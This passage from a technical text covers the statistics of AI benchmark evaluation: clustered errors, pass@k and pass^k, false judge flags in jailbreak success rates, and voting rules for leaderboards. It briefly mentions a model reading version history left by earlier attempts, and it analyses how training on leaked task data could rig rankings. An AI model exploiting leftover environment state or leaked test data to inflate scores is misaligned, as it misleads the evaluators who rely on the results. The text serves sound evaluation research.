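Correlations on real benchmarks can be far higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, with about 45 questions per rule on average. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.896 across 30 models. This gives a design effect of about 40, so the benchmark is equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. At a score of 75%, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.2 points to 7.5, and the benchmark cannot separate three leading models within one point of each other.

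The same problem can affect safety tests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a recorded failure. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for this if the results are roughly independent. If its prompts came in groups of 25 from shared templates, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect would be 3.4 and the 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones. This conversion is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of a score, not the chance of seeing no failures.

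Failures can cluster within a single item too. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply false or conflicting information. Tasks have five or six required checks on average, and a model passes a task only if it satisfies all of them. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 66.7% of the checks. If it had failed them independently, it would have passed 13.8% of the tasks, but it passed 28.7% because its failures were concentrated in some tasks, leaving more of the others free of errors. Under an all-or-nothing rule, correlation between failures changes the score as well as its uncertainty.

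On short tasks, 11 of the 15 models were significantly more likely to fail a second check after failing one. Lai and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes that ruin the rest of the task. On long tasks, the failures were close to independent.

The tasks also come in packages of ten that share a workspace, but the reported standard errors match the formula for 600 independent tasks. For example, the standard error for Claude Opus 5's pass rate of 25.2% is 1.8 points. A correlation of 0.1 between tasks in the same package would raise it to 2.4 points.

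### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator does not need to know r in advance. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which comes directly from the results. For each cluster, we add up the differences between the item results and the overall score, and square the total. We then add these squares across clusters, take the square root and divide by the number of items:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² ),

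where s_ic is the result on item i of cluster c and s̄ is the overall score. If the results in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the differences pile up before we square them. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel.

Miller calculated standard errors with and without accounting for clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems in several languages, for a total of 2,500 items, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. This increase corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only about 10%.

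For a ranking, the same calculation uses the difference between the two models on each item. A cluster that is hard for both models then adds little to the error, which comes mainly from clusters that suit one model better than the other. In the 500-item example, A leads by 12 items in one cluster and trails by two across the rest, for a net lead of 2 points. However evenly those two items are spread, the clustered standard error of that lead is at least 2.4 points, which is larger than the lead.

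Kotawala tested whether MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, is large enough to separate its top ten models. The benchmark counted as large enough for a gap between neighbouring models if it would detect a gap of that size 80% of the time. It was too small for four of the nine gaps when Kotawala treated the questions as independent, and for six when Kotawala clustered them by subject. Fourteen clusters are few for such an estimate, but the result held when Kotawala resampled the subjects.

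Clustered standard errors estimate how much the score would vary if the makers had drawn other clusters of the same kind. They assume that the results in each cluster are correct. If a leak gave A some of its 22 passes, A's score is too high, and a wider interval does not correct it.

A single odd cluster at least widens the interval, but a fault spread evenly across clusters may not. Suppose a formatting bug makes B fail one item it would otherwise have passed in each of the 20 clusters. A's lead grows by 20 items, but the clustered standard error of the lead stays the same because every cluster has shifted by the same amount.

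### Counting clusters

The reversal count, the smallest number of changed items that reverses a claim, is hard to interpret when items go wrong together. The *cluster reversal count* is the same minimum counted in whole clusters. The simplest way to find it is to delete clusters. Without the one in which A does unusually well, the scores are

A: 358/475 = 75.4%

B: 360/475 = 75.8%.

B leads, so the claim that A beats B has a cluster reversal count of one out of 20. Its item reversal count is 11 if only A's results can change. One leak or one broken container could cause 11 mistakes that all favour A, though that many separate mistakes may seem unlikely.

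A rough calculation shows that a fault is much more likely to put B ahead of A if it strikes whole clusters. Suppose a fault removes 1% of A's passes on average and doesn't affect B's results. If it strikes each pass independently, A loses about four passes, and the chance of losing the 11 needed for a reversal is about 0.2%. If it instead strikes each cluster with a probability of 1% and removes all of A's passes there, the average loss is the same, but the chance of hitting at least one of the 20 clusters is 18%. A passes 19 items per cluster on average, and losing any cluster with 11 or more passes is enough to put B ahead.

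Other claims about the same model can depend on other clusters. The claim that A scores at least 75% still holds if we delete the cluster where A most outperforms B, since A then scores 75.4%. It is false if we instead delete a cluster in which A passes 24 or 25 of the items.

*Leave-one-cluster-out* turns the idea into a routine check:

1. Group the items by something that could fail as a unit, such as their source, template, grader or container, before looking at which groups favour which model.
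2. Delete one group at a time and recompute both scores on the remaining items.
3. Report the smallest lead that results, and name every group whose deletion reverses the order.
4. If no single deletion reverses it, delete the groups in order of the leader's advantage, largest first, until the order changes. The number deleted is the cluster reversal count.
5. Repeat the check with other groupings, because a fault in a grader may cut across projects or subjects.

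Oh's measure of stability relies on the same kind of deletion.

A reversal is a reason to examine the group, but the group may not be faulty. A model trained specifically for database work should get its lead from database tasks, and deleting them would remove the best evidence of what it can do. The check also misses faults that affect every group, such as the formatting bug that makes B fail one extra task in each cluster.

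Choosing the groups is harder when they differ greatly in size. According to Brand and Denain, Django supplies nearly half of the items in SWE-bench Verified, and the five largest of the 12 projects supply over 80%. A fault in how the harness sets up Django could therefore affect more than 200 items. Deleting all the Django items would remove so much of the benchmark that a reversal would be hard to interpret. Splitting them into smaller groups, for example by Django version, would make the check more informative.

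The imbalance also raises the design effect. With unequal clusters, we can replace m in the formula with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which gives large clusters more weight. If Django makes up 45% of the items, it alone contributes about 101 to this figure. A correlation of only 0.05 within projects would then give a design effect of at least 6, so the 500 items would provide no more information than about 83 independent ones.

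### The median of the clusters

*Median-of-means* calculates the mean of each cluster and reports the median of these means. This limits every cluster's influence in advance, so no one has to decide what to do about a suspicious cluster. The mean of 25 pass/fail items can take 26 values, so this median separates models better than a median of single items.

With 20 clusters, the score stays within the range of the uncorrupted clusters as long as no more than nine are corrupted. The breakdown point is therefore 10/20, or half the clusters. If all the errors fall in nine clusters, up to 225 of the 500 results can be wrong without moving the score outside that range.

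We can also compute A's lead in each cluster and take the median. Suppose A and B tie in 17 clusters, B leads by one item in each of two others, and A leads by 12 items in the last. The median lead is zero, and it would still be zero if A led by 25 in that last cluster.

The protection is weaker when errors are scattered across clusters. If all 20 clusters have the same mean, one false failure in each of 11 clusters lowers the median by four points, because each item is worth four points in a cluster of 25. The same 11 errors lower the plain mean by only 2.2 points.

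Unequal cluster sizes are a problem here too. The six smallest projects in SWE-bench Verified make up half of the clusters but hold less than a fifth of the items, so corrupting those six alone would be enough to reach the breakdown point.

Even on sound data, the median is less precise than the plain mean. If the cluster means are roughly normally distributed, its standard error is about 25% larger, which would raise A's from 4.6 to 5.8 points. A more serious problem is that the median does not reflect real weaknesses confined to a minority of clusters. A model that passes every item in 11 clusters and fails every item in the other nine has a plain mean of 55% and a median-of-means score of 100%.

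## Scores over repeated attempts

A model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified items and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Many evaluators therefore let the model try each item several times. They may average the results, count the item as passed if any attempt succeeds, or count it as passed only if every attempt succeeds. An occasional grading mistake barely changes the average, but it can decide the result under the other two rules.

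### From attempts to a score

Suppose a model makes n attempts at an item and the grader records c successes. The share c/n estimates pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. To estimate pass@k, an evaluator could simply make k attempts and check whether at least one of them succeeded. But this gives every item a score of 0 or 1, and the total varies a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead made 200 attempts at each of 164 programming problems and used the formula

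pass@k = average over items of [1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. C(n − c, k) counts the picks that contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record all failed.

With one success in ten attempts, half of all possible groups of five include the success, so pass@5 is 0.5. Putting the 10% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 0.41. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because it allows the same recorded failure to appear more than once in a group of five.

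Customer-service agents have to handle the same request correctly every time, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The paper estimates it by averaging C(c, k)/C(n, k) over tasks, where c is the number of successes in n attempts. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts at a task has an estimated pass^5 of 0.5 on that task, because half of the possible groups of five attempts include the one failure.

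Both formulas assume that the attempts at an item are independent draws under the same conditions. Independence can fail when attempts share an environment. In Anthropic's internal tests, for example, Claude read version history left behind by earlier attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a more basic misuse, in which n is the number of test cases for a single solution instead of the number of attempts.

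In safety tests, a "success" is a response that the grader records as unsafe, so a high score is bad. *Cortex* (2026) uses Chen and colleagues' formula for attack success within k tries, while *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request only if all k attempts succeed. The term "attack success rate" can therefore refer to either quantity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method could succeed on any of 392 responses per request, while the older one had only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

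### What one wrong attempt can do

Suppose an evaluator makes exactly k attempts at an item and c of them really succeed. The number of grading errors that can change the item's result depends on the direction of the errors:

| Score | Errors that turn a fail into a pass | Errors that turn a pass into a fail |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 1 false success | c false failures, one for every real success |
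| pass^k | k − c false successes, one for every real failure | 1 false failure |

If the evaluator makes more than k attempts at an item, a single grading error moves the item's score only part of the way between 0 and 1. When all n attempts failed but one is wrongly graded as a success, the item's pass@k rises from 0 to k/n. With 200 attempts, for example, pass@100 rises from 0 to 0.5. One false failure among n successes lowers pass^k by the same amount, k/n.

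An item's result has a breakdown point of 1/k in its sensitive direction, so the share of attempts that must be misgraded to flip it shrinks as k grows. Suppose A leads B by 10 items on pass@50, with 50 attempts at each of 500 items. If B fails all 50 attempts on at least 11 items, one false success on each of 11 such items puts B ahead. Those 11 errors are 0.044% of B's 25,000 graded attempts.

False failures would reverse the order only if the grader rejected every one of A's successes on 11 items. This usually takes many more errors, but some items pass on a single success in 50 attempts, so one false failure loses the item. Raising k tends to add more of these items, because the model rarely solves them.

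### How small error rates grow

If the grader wrongly accepts each failed attempt with probability d, independently of the others, it rejects all k attempts at an unsolved item with probability (1 − d)^k. The item therefore passes with probability

1 − (1 − d)^k,

which is close to kd as long as kd is small. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and on 40 of them the model never succeeds but the grader accepts 5% of its wrong answers.

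| Attempts (k) | Chance that one of the 40 items passes | Rise in the headline score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 23% | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 40% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 92% | 7.4 points |
| 100 | 99% | 8.0 points |

The rise levels off at eight points because the 40 items make up 8% of the benchmark. Pass@1, the plain average, is 0.4 points too high whether the evaluator estimates it from one attempt per item or a hundred.

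Items that the model sometimes solves gain less. If an attempt really succeeds with probability p, the faulty grader raises the item's pass@k by

(1 − p)^k × [1 − (1 − d)^k],

and the first factor is close to zero for any item that the model would almost certainly solve within k attempts. A grader that treats all wrong answers alike can therefore still cause a differential fault. If A always solves the 40 items and B never does, B gains 7.4 points on pass@50 and A gains nothing.

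Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that two graders can agree on single attempts but differ widely over repeated ones. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to a small open model, Llama 2-7B. They graded the responses with a text check, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as unsafe, and with a judge model, which follows a scoring guide. With one response per request, neither grader flagged any as unsafe. With 100 responses per request, the text check flagged at least one response for every request, and the judge model did so for half of them. When Nguyen and colleagues read the responses themselves, they informally estimated that about 42% of requests had produced an unsafe response. Some of the responses that had raised the scores were incoherent.

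False failures accumulate in the same way under pass^k. If a model always solves an item but infrastructure errors cause 2% of attempts to fail, the item's pass^8 is 0.98⁸, or about 0.85, while its pass@8 stays at practically 1.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic found container error rates of 5.8% under a strict resource limit and 2.1% under a looser one. If these errors were equally likely on every attempt, a perfect model would score 62% on pass^8 under the strict limit and 84% under the looser one, while its average scores would differ by less than four points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, running the tasks with ample resources to find limits that no longer affect the score.

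### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Real attempts at the same item tend to have the same result, because some items are easy for a model and others are beyond it. Two models can have the same pass@1 and very different scores over ten attempts. In each row of this table, the average chance of success is 20%:

| How the chance of success varies between items | Correlation between two attempts at an item | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
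|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item has a 20% chance | 0 | 20% | 89% | almost 0% |
| The chances spread between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 46% | 3% |
| A fifth of the items always pass, the rest never do | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For a given average score, correlation between attempts lowers pass@k and raises pass^k, even when the grader makes no mistakes. A reader therefore cannot work out either score from pass@1 alone.

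Published results fall well inside these extremes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, its pass@10 would be 96%, but it is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of them. On the retail tasks in τ-bench, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If the tasks had all been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%.

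The middle row of the table uses a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with shape parameters α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that, with a beta distribution, the share of items without a successful attack after k attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 0.2, halving that share takes about 32 times as many attempts. If every item had a 20% chance of success on each attempt, halving it would take about three more attempts.

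Grading errors can also be correlated across attempts, which limits how much their effect grows with k. Suppose the 5% error rate on the 40 unsolved items comes entirely from two items whose tests always accept the model's wrong answer. Those two items pass on every attempt and the other 38 never do, so the score is 0.4 points too high for every k. Likewise, if infrastructure failures always hit the same 2% of items, a perfect model loses two points on pass^8 instead of 15. Although scattered errors are less harmful in a plain average, they distort pass@k and pass^k more because each can change the result of a different item.

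Which of two models scores higher can also depend on k. A model that always solves 30% of the items and never solves the rest scores ten points higher on pass@1 than a model with a 20% chance on every item. On pass@10, the first model still scores 30%, while the second scores about 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed the mechanism behind this in a safety test. About 20% of single responses were unsafe in most of the sampling settings they tried. The share of requests with at least one unsafe response in 49 still rose a great deal between settings, because more requests went from almost no chance of an unsafe response to a small chance.

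In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack method scored 64% and another 32%. When they changed the number and arrangement of attempts, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. This changed both how the first method searches and how many responses it gets, so the number of attempts may explain only part of the reversal.

An evaluator who chooses k after seeing the results can sometimes choose the winner. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the numbers of attempts beforehand and reporting the whole sequence of scores. Very large values of k also give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck, so *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports pass@k only up to k = 32.

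### Choosing one answer out of many

A high pass@k means that at least one of the k attempts is probably correct, but the user still has to identify which one. In Iyengar's data, at least one of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts is correct on up to 98% of the MATH problems, while the most common answer is correct only about 43% of the time. Many systems instead use a *verifier*, a grader that accepts or rejects each attempt, and submit an answer it accepts.

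Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and the verifier accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, Iyengar shows that after N attempts it submits a correct one with probability

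(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The ceiling a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 83% on an item with p = 20% but only 17% on an item with p = 1%. With enough attempts, though, the recorded pass@k would be nearly 100% on both items.

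Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. For some weak models, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on its first attempt, so these models cannot match GPT-4o however many attempts they make.

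The paper then scored each correct submission as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts. The remaining problems were hard, and an accepted solution to one of them was more likely to be wrong.

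*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If a share p of the answers to an item are correct, and the verifier accepts a share e of wrong answers and a share r of all answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − p)e/r. For e = 1%, this is 4% on an item where the verifier accepts one answer in five, and 19% where it accepts one in twenty. Where it accepts only one in a hundred, every accepted answer is wrong. For the paper, human experts checked samples of accepted answers and found the same trend. An evaluator short of time should therefore first check the items that passed with only one accepted answer.

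Iyengar's later measurements are compatible with the finding about weak models because they use a different denominator. Iyengar measures the share of wrong solutions that pass the tests, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing solutions that are wrong. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate was almost perfectly correlated with ability. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 87%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions would be wrong, compared with 4% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

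A strict verifier can lower an agent's score because it also rejects correct answers. Iyengar examined an agent that resolved 32.5% of issues on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. Filtering its solutions through a language-model verifier lowered this to 25.1%, since the agent had no second attempt when the verifier rejected a correct solution.

Asking the verifier several times helps only if its errors vary. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge model with the majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than the single verdict. On the mathematics set MATH-500, it accepted slightly more, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

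### Requiring more than one flag

Safety evaluations commonly use the pass@k rule, which counts an attack as successful if a judge flags any of the sampled responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how accurate these flags are. People labeled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four open models under five attack methods, and found that many were harmless. Four other judges then rated a balanced selection of the responses and on average did only slightly better than chance.

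The sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged, so these figures do not describe how judges perform on ordinary responses or cover harmful responses that this judge missed. But flagged responses determine an attack success rate, so the sample is suitable for estimating how much false flags inflate it.

One attack method draws up to 10,000 responses per request. With that many, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would still flag at least one response to 63% of the requests the model handles safely. The researchers corrected the reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Precision varies with the attack and the model, so no single correction factor works for all of them.

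The other remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flags are right, a single flag means a 30% chance that the model produced something harmful. With five flags and independent errors, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But the errors may not be independent, since a judge that misreads one type of harmless reply can flag it five times. Adding more judges is not a reliable safeguard either, because the study's panel was sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

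An evaluator can make this remedy a fixed rule by counting a request only if the judge flags at least m of k responses. The judge then has to make m false flags before a request that the model handled safely is counted. If the judge correctly flags c responses, it would have to miss c − m + 1 of them for the request not to be counted. Setting m = 1 gives the pass@k rule and m = k gives the pass^k rule.

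Counting a request as a failure only when the judge flags several responses protects against false flags but misses rare failures. Suppose a model never responds harmfully, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. With 100 responses per request, the judge flags at least one response for 63% of requests, but three or more for only 8%. Now suppose the model responds harmfully 2% of the time, and the judge makes no mistakes. Requiring one flag catches 87% of requests, while requiring three catches only 32%. When a request has only one or two flags, a person could instead read the flagged responses, count the real failures and discard the false flags.

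## Rankings that combine many tasks

Many leaderboards rank models on a suite of tasks instead of a single list of items. Each task is a dataset with its own score for each model, such as one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, so one leak or broken grader can corrupt a whole task. How much this changes the overall ranking depends on the rule that combines the tasks. Researchers have studied these rules using voting theory, treating models as candidates and each task as a voter that ranks them by score.

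### Six ways to count the votes

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which combine scores, from ordinal ones, which combine only the rankings that the scores produce. The first two rules below are cardinal and the other four are ordinal.

- The *mean over tasks* is the average of a model's task scores.
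- The *median over tasks* is the middle one of its task scores.
- The *Borda count* gives a model one point for every model it beats on a task and adds up the points over all tasks.
- The *mean win rate* is the share of the other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks. If there are no ties, it produces the same order as the Borda count.
- *Pairwise majority* places one model above another if it scores higher on more than half of the tasks. A model that beats every other model this way is called a Condorcet winner.
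- The *Kemeny consensus* is the order that disagrees least with the tasks. For every possible order of the models, we count the pairs that each task ranks the other way round, add these counts over the tasks, and choose the order with the smallest total.

Suppose three models have these scores on five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
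| Model Y | 87 | 76 | 67 | 56 | 49 |
| Model Z | 82 | 81 | 60 | 62 | 40 |

X comes first under all six rules. Suppose the answers to task 2 leak into Y's training data and raise Y's score on that task from 76 to 96.

| Rule | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | X 70, Y 67, Z 65 | **Y 71**, X 70, Z 65 |
| Median | X 70, Y 67, Z 62 | X 70, Y 67, Z 62 |
| Borda count | X 8, Z 4, Y 3 | X 7, Y 5, Z 3 |
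| Mean win rate | X 80%, Z 40%, Y 30% | X 70%, Y 50%, Z 30% |
| Pairwise majority | X beats Y 5–0 and Z 3–2 | X beats Y 4–1 and Z 3–2 |
| Kemeny consensus | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

Only the mean ranks Y first. Under the ordinal rules, Y gains no more from winning task 2 by 15 points than from winning it by one point.

Y's median does not change here, partly by luck, because Y's score on task 2 was already above it. If the leak had instead raised Y's score on task 5 from 49 to 79, Y's median would have risen from 67 to 76, putting Y ahead of X. The ordinal rules would still have placed X first.

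### Bribing the tasks

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a chosen model to first place. This is a reversal count in whole tasks that allows only changes that raise the chosen model's scores.

They treat such training as a form of bribery. In *shift bribery*, a problem from the computational study of elections, someone pays voters to move a favoured candidate up their rankings, while the other candidates keep their relative order. Training on a task's data similarly raises the chosen model in that task's ranking without changing its rivals' scores. Each task has a fixed price, however far the model rises, so under an ordinal rule in which a higher place never hurts, the developer may as well push the model to the top of every task it pays for.

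For the mean, the cheapest strategy is simple. Let G₁ be the largest number of points the model could gain on any task, G₂ the next largest, and so on. If there are m tasks and the model's mean is Δ below the leader's, the developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ mΔ.

For the median, the model has to reach the best rival median on about half of the tasks, so the developer needs one additional task for each one the model is short. The calculation is harder for pairwise majority and mean win rate because the same choice of tasks has to let the model catch up with every rival, and a task that helps against one rival may not help against another. Gordienko and colleagues write both cases as integer programs, which are optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices, and solve them exactly.

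In the small example, Y can rank first with one perfect task score under the mean or the median, but it needs two under the Borda count (tasks 2 and 4) and three under pairwise majority.

The researchers made the same calculation for two real suites. They took each model in turn as the one to promote and set its score to 100% on every task in the training set. One suite was MMLU, with results for 22 models from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation project. The other was BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

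| Rule | Median number of MMLU subjects needed (of 57) | Median number of BBH tasks needed (of 24) | Models needing five or fewer, MMLU | Models needing five or fewer, BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% | 0.49% |

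Mean win rate is by far the hardest rule for a typical model to manipulate. When raw scores are averaged, a few perfect scores can make up for weak results elsewhere, because a perfect score is well above the leader's usual score. Under mean win rate, a leader that beats 95% of its rivals on most tasks is already close to the maximum, so a model that usually beats half of its rivals would have to come first on about 90% of the tasks to match it.

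Results for the typical model are a poor guide to the top of a leaderboard, where a false ranking matters most. The columns for five tasks or fewer are more relevant there, although the MMLU percentages represent only three, two, one and one of the 22 models. Each count includes the existing leader, which needs no tasks. Two other models could therefore reach first place with five subjects under the mean, but none could under pairwise majority or mean win rate. The uncertainty is large because the sample includes so few developers, and the 95% interval for the mean's 14% runs from 0% to 32%.

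On BBH, the mean and the median are about equally easy to manipulate. A typical model needs twelve tasks under the median rule, the most that rule can ever require there, so it must start below the best rival median on every task. Many of the 4,507 models are variants from the same source. When Gordienko and colleagues kept only the best model from each of the 718 sources, the median requirement for mean win rate fell from 22 tasks to 21, and the median requirements for the other rules stayed the same.

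The mean's poor result also reflects how much weak models can gain from a perfect score. To separate this from the effect of the aggregation rule, the researchers divided the number of tasks needed under the mean by the number needed if every task offered the model's average gain. The median ratio was 0.57 on MMLU and 0.81 on BBH, so choosing the best tasks saves a developer less effort on BBH than on MMLU. On comparable measures, mean win rate still scored highest, at 0.90 on MMLU and 0.92 on BBH.

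Gordienko and colleagues also prove that choosing the smallest set of tasks is *NP-hard* under the Borda count, and under mean win rate when there are no ties. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and one that did would also solve a large class of other problems thought to be intractable. This gives little protection in practice, because they found exact answers for both suites, and a fast method exists that never needs more than one and a half times the minimum number of tasks plus one. The result also gives no protection against accidental leaks or bugs, which don't involve searching for the smallest set.

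The model of manipulation favours the developer, because in practice leaked data may raise a score only partly, and training on it can make an AI model worse at other tasks. The counts are therefore the minimum that a successful manipulation would require, and do not estimate how often manipulation happens.

### Corrupted tasks and the whole order

A corrupted task can also change the order of the systems below first place. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, tested this with simulated scores for 20 systems on 20 tasks, each with 20 items. The systems had a known true order, but because of random noise, a better system did not always score higher. To corrupt a task, the researchers replaced its scores with new ones that followed the reverse order. They measured the share of pairs of systems that the final ranking put in the wrong order, and repeated the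 experiment with smaller and larger differences between the systems.

With the mean, the error exceeded 75% after 2, 3 or 5 tasks were corrupted, depending on the differences between systems. With a Borda count over the rankings from all 400 items, this took 5, 7 or 10 corrupted tasks. The most robust method was a two-stage Borda count, which ranked the systems within each task and then combined the 20 task rankings. With this method, it took 10 or 11 corrupted tasks.

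The two-stage method does better because each corrupted task supplies only one of the 20 rankings, however consistent its item results are. But the experiment's design also puts the mean at a disadvantage. In a corrupted task, neighbouring systems differ by one point on average, while in a sound task they differ by at most one point and usually less. If the sound difference is a quarter of a point, five corrupted tasks outweigh the other 15, since 5 × 1 is more than 15 × 0.25. If the differences were equal, the mean would also rank the systems correctly until about half of the tasks were corrupted. The result shows the danger of a corrupted task with an unusually wide spread of scores. Such a spread is more likely when tasks use different scales than when all scores are percentages.

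Ordinal rules can be fragile too. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, adapt the breakdown point to rankings. No ranking can move infinitely far from another, so they use a *breakdown function*:

ε*(δ) = the smallest share of votes that someone must change to move the consensus by a distance of at least δ.

They usually measure distance by the share of pairs that change order, so δ = 0 means the same ranking and δ = 1 means its exact reverse. They derive an upper limit on ε*(δ) for the Kemeny consensus from an attack that replaces some votes for the consensus order with votes for its reverse. A lower limit also applies to other consensus rankings.

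In one of their examples, with four candidates, changing less than 5% of the votes can reverse at least half of the pairs in the Kemeny consensus. In a suite of 24 tasks, a single task accounts for about 4% of the votes. How easily the consensus changes depends on how much the voters agree. An attacker has to change a large share of the votes to move it if nearly all voters give the same ranking, but a slight change can completely reverse it if every order is about equally common. When the votes are concentrated on two rankings that differ only in one neighbouring pair, that pair is easy to swap but the rest of the order is secure.

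Goibert and colleagues therefore recommend allowing ties. Their method starts with a consensus ranking and merges similar candidates into groups of equal rank, so a few changed votes can no longer reorder close candidates. For a leaderboard, this would mean reporting several models as joint leaders when the tasks do not clearly separate them.

### The costs of using ranks

Under the Borda count and mean win rate, the order of two models can depend on which other models are on the list. Before the leak in the example, Z has four Borda points and Y has three. If X is removed, Y has three points and Z has two, because Y beats Z on three of the five tasks. Neither model's task scores have changed. Zhang and Hardt connect this weakness to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of any rule that combines rankings. They also find a trade-off between diversity and stability: the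 more a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of the models, the more sensitive its overall ranking is to irrelevant changes.

Pairwise majority avoids this dependence for any two models, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose one task ranks three models in the order X, Y, Z; a second, Y, Z, X; and a third, Z, X, Y. X beats Y on two of the three tasks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no model beats both of the others. Gordienko and colleagues found that MMLU and BBH each have a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other by pairwise majority, so no cycle affects first place. A Kemeny consensus, an order that minimizes total disagreement with the tasks, always exists, but finding one is NP-hard in general. Colombo and colleagues approximate it with the Borda count, which is fast to compute and gives an order whose total disagreement is at most five times the minimum.

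All the ordinal rules discard the size of each difference in score. Suppose model A scores 81 on three tasks and 20 on two others, while model B scores 80 on the first three and 90 on the other two. Model A wins by pairwise majority, 3–2, although its mean is 56.6 and model B's is 84. Anyone who needed a model for all five kinds of task would choose model B.

### HELM's switch to the mean

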